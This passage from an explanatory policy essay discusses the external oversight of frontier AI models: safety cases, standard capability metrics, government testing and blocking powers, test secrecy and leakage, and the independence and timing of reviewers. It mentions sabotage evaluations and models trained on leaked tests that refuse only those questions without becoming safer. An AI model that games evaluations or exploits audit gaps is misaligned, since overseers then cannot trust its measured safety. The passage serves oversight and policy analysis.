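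*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings after a serious incident.

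The best argument for these guidelines is that they apply before a dangerous model is finished, when OpenAI would still lose fairly little by stopping. They also assign one person to disagree. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which was still introducing the practices when it published them. Outsiders can verify the result only to the extent that auditors see the whole case and can say publicly what is wrong with it.

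Safety cases also make companies hard to compare, since each writes its own argument. One proposal is to combine them with a standard set of "precursory capabilities", skills that a model is likely to develop before it crosses a threshold. For cyberattacks, these might include gaining initial access to a defended network. If every developer measured the same skills in the same way, a regulator could see which models were approaching a threshold, and each company would use its safety case to explain what its scores meant given its safeguards. A company would revise its argument if a score was unexpected, and could develop a new metric if it found a weak point in the argument.

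This would make measurements much more repeatable and give more warning than a yes-or-no decision. But developers would have a strong incentive to work towards the standard scores, and leading models would eventually pass every test, as they did with the hacking puzzles. An independent party would have to keep replacing the metrics, and each replacement would make comparisons with older models harder.

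### Government testing and the power to block

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, on top of testing by companies and independent experts. Its main argument is that the most capable models may have new abilities that nobody understands well, and governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. For instance, a government tester could know which step in a weapons programme has stopped real groups, and wouldn't have to reveal this to the developer. Microsoft also wants legislation that lets governments impose gradually stronger measures, from requests for more information to limits on computing power.

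A few days earlier, Amodei had proposed going further. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and all frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

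Amodei argues that checks should be compulsory because one careless company can endanger everyone, however well the others behave. Compulsory checks would also fix a weakness of the voluntary arrangements, which let the companies that most need checking refuse it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

Both companies are asking for rules that would bind their competitors, and large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. That is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't refute the argument. A more serious objection is that an agency with too few skilled people may approve models after superficial tests, and the public may trust its approval more than it should.

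Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the government must prove a model dangerous or the developer must prove it safe. In the "zone of ambiguity" between clear safety and clear danger, the first rule would let the government block almost nothing, and the second might mean the developer could never release the model. The term "unacceptable risk" doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. A law could set a different burden for each measure, so that doubt about a model's safety would be enough to require monitoring but the government would need stronger evidence to stop a release.

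Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to prioritise AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

### Secret tests and leaked tests

Attackers could learn which steps matter most from a detailed test of weapons knowledge, so developers keep many such tests secret. The measurements most relevant to catastrophe are therefore often the hardest to repeat. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

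An outsider can also check whether secrecy is justified. Anthropic made five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR (2026) read the redacted passages and concluded that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Such a check takes little work and makes it harder for a company to hide bad news by calling it confidential. But each additional reader gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

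The questions and answers of a published test can end up in a model's training data. This usually inflates the score on a test of dangerous skills, which leads to a false alarm. It is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular questions without becoming safer in general.

An evaluator can look for leaks by comparing scores on published tasks with scores on equally difficult unseen ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 75 to 65 percent, the evaluator would need about 330 tasks of each kind, and few realistic tests of dangerous skills are that large. An independent body could help by keeping a stock of unseen tasks and retiring each one after a few uses.

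### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer whose income depends on AI companies has a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's policy, organisations with a financial interest in the company can't be reviewers, and reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, and if little of that comes from developers, it can displease them without risking much of its funding.

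Commercial evaluators are in a harder position. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has plenty of other income, but some of it comes from helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding model and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

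Letting companies choose their reviewers can defeat the purpose even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company can consult all five and publish only the most favourable opinion, its chance of getting a clearance is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to engage external evaluators. The Decoder reports that the proposals include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent companies from shopping for favorable ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, similar to the one that oversees US accounting firms.

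### Time to check

Reviewers often get too little time or finish too late. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release. METR's review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more thorough, but it appeared a month after the report, by which time the public had been using the model for weeks.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Meta's two cyber reports came ten weeks apart. If new models came out at that pace, a 30-day review that began on release day would describe the latest model for only 40 days after the review ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit remains valid, and the audit to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Under their proposal, auditors would review slow-changing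 matters such as company governance periodically, review again after each major release or incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

Embedded evaluators can save time by learning how a company works before a decision is due. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before its board considers a report, and may later require this. Voluntary reviewers still can't make a company wait for their answer. A government with the power to block a release could, but this would delay useful models while it decided.
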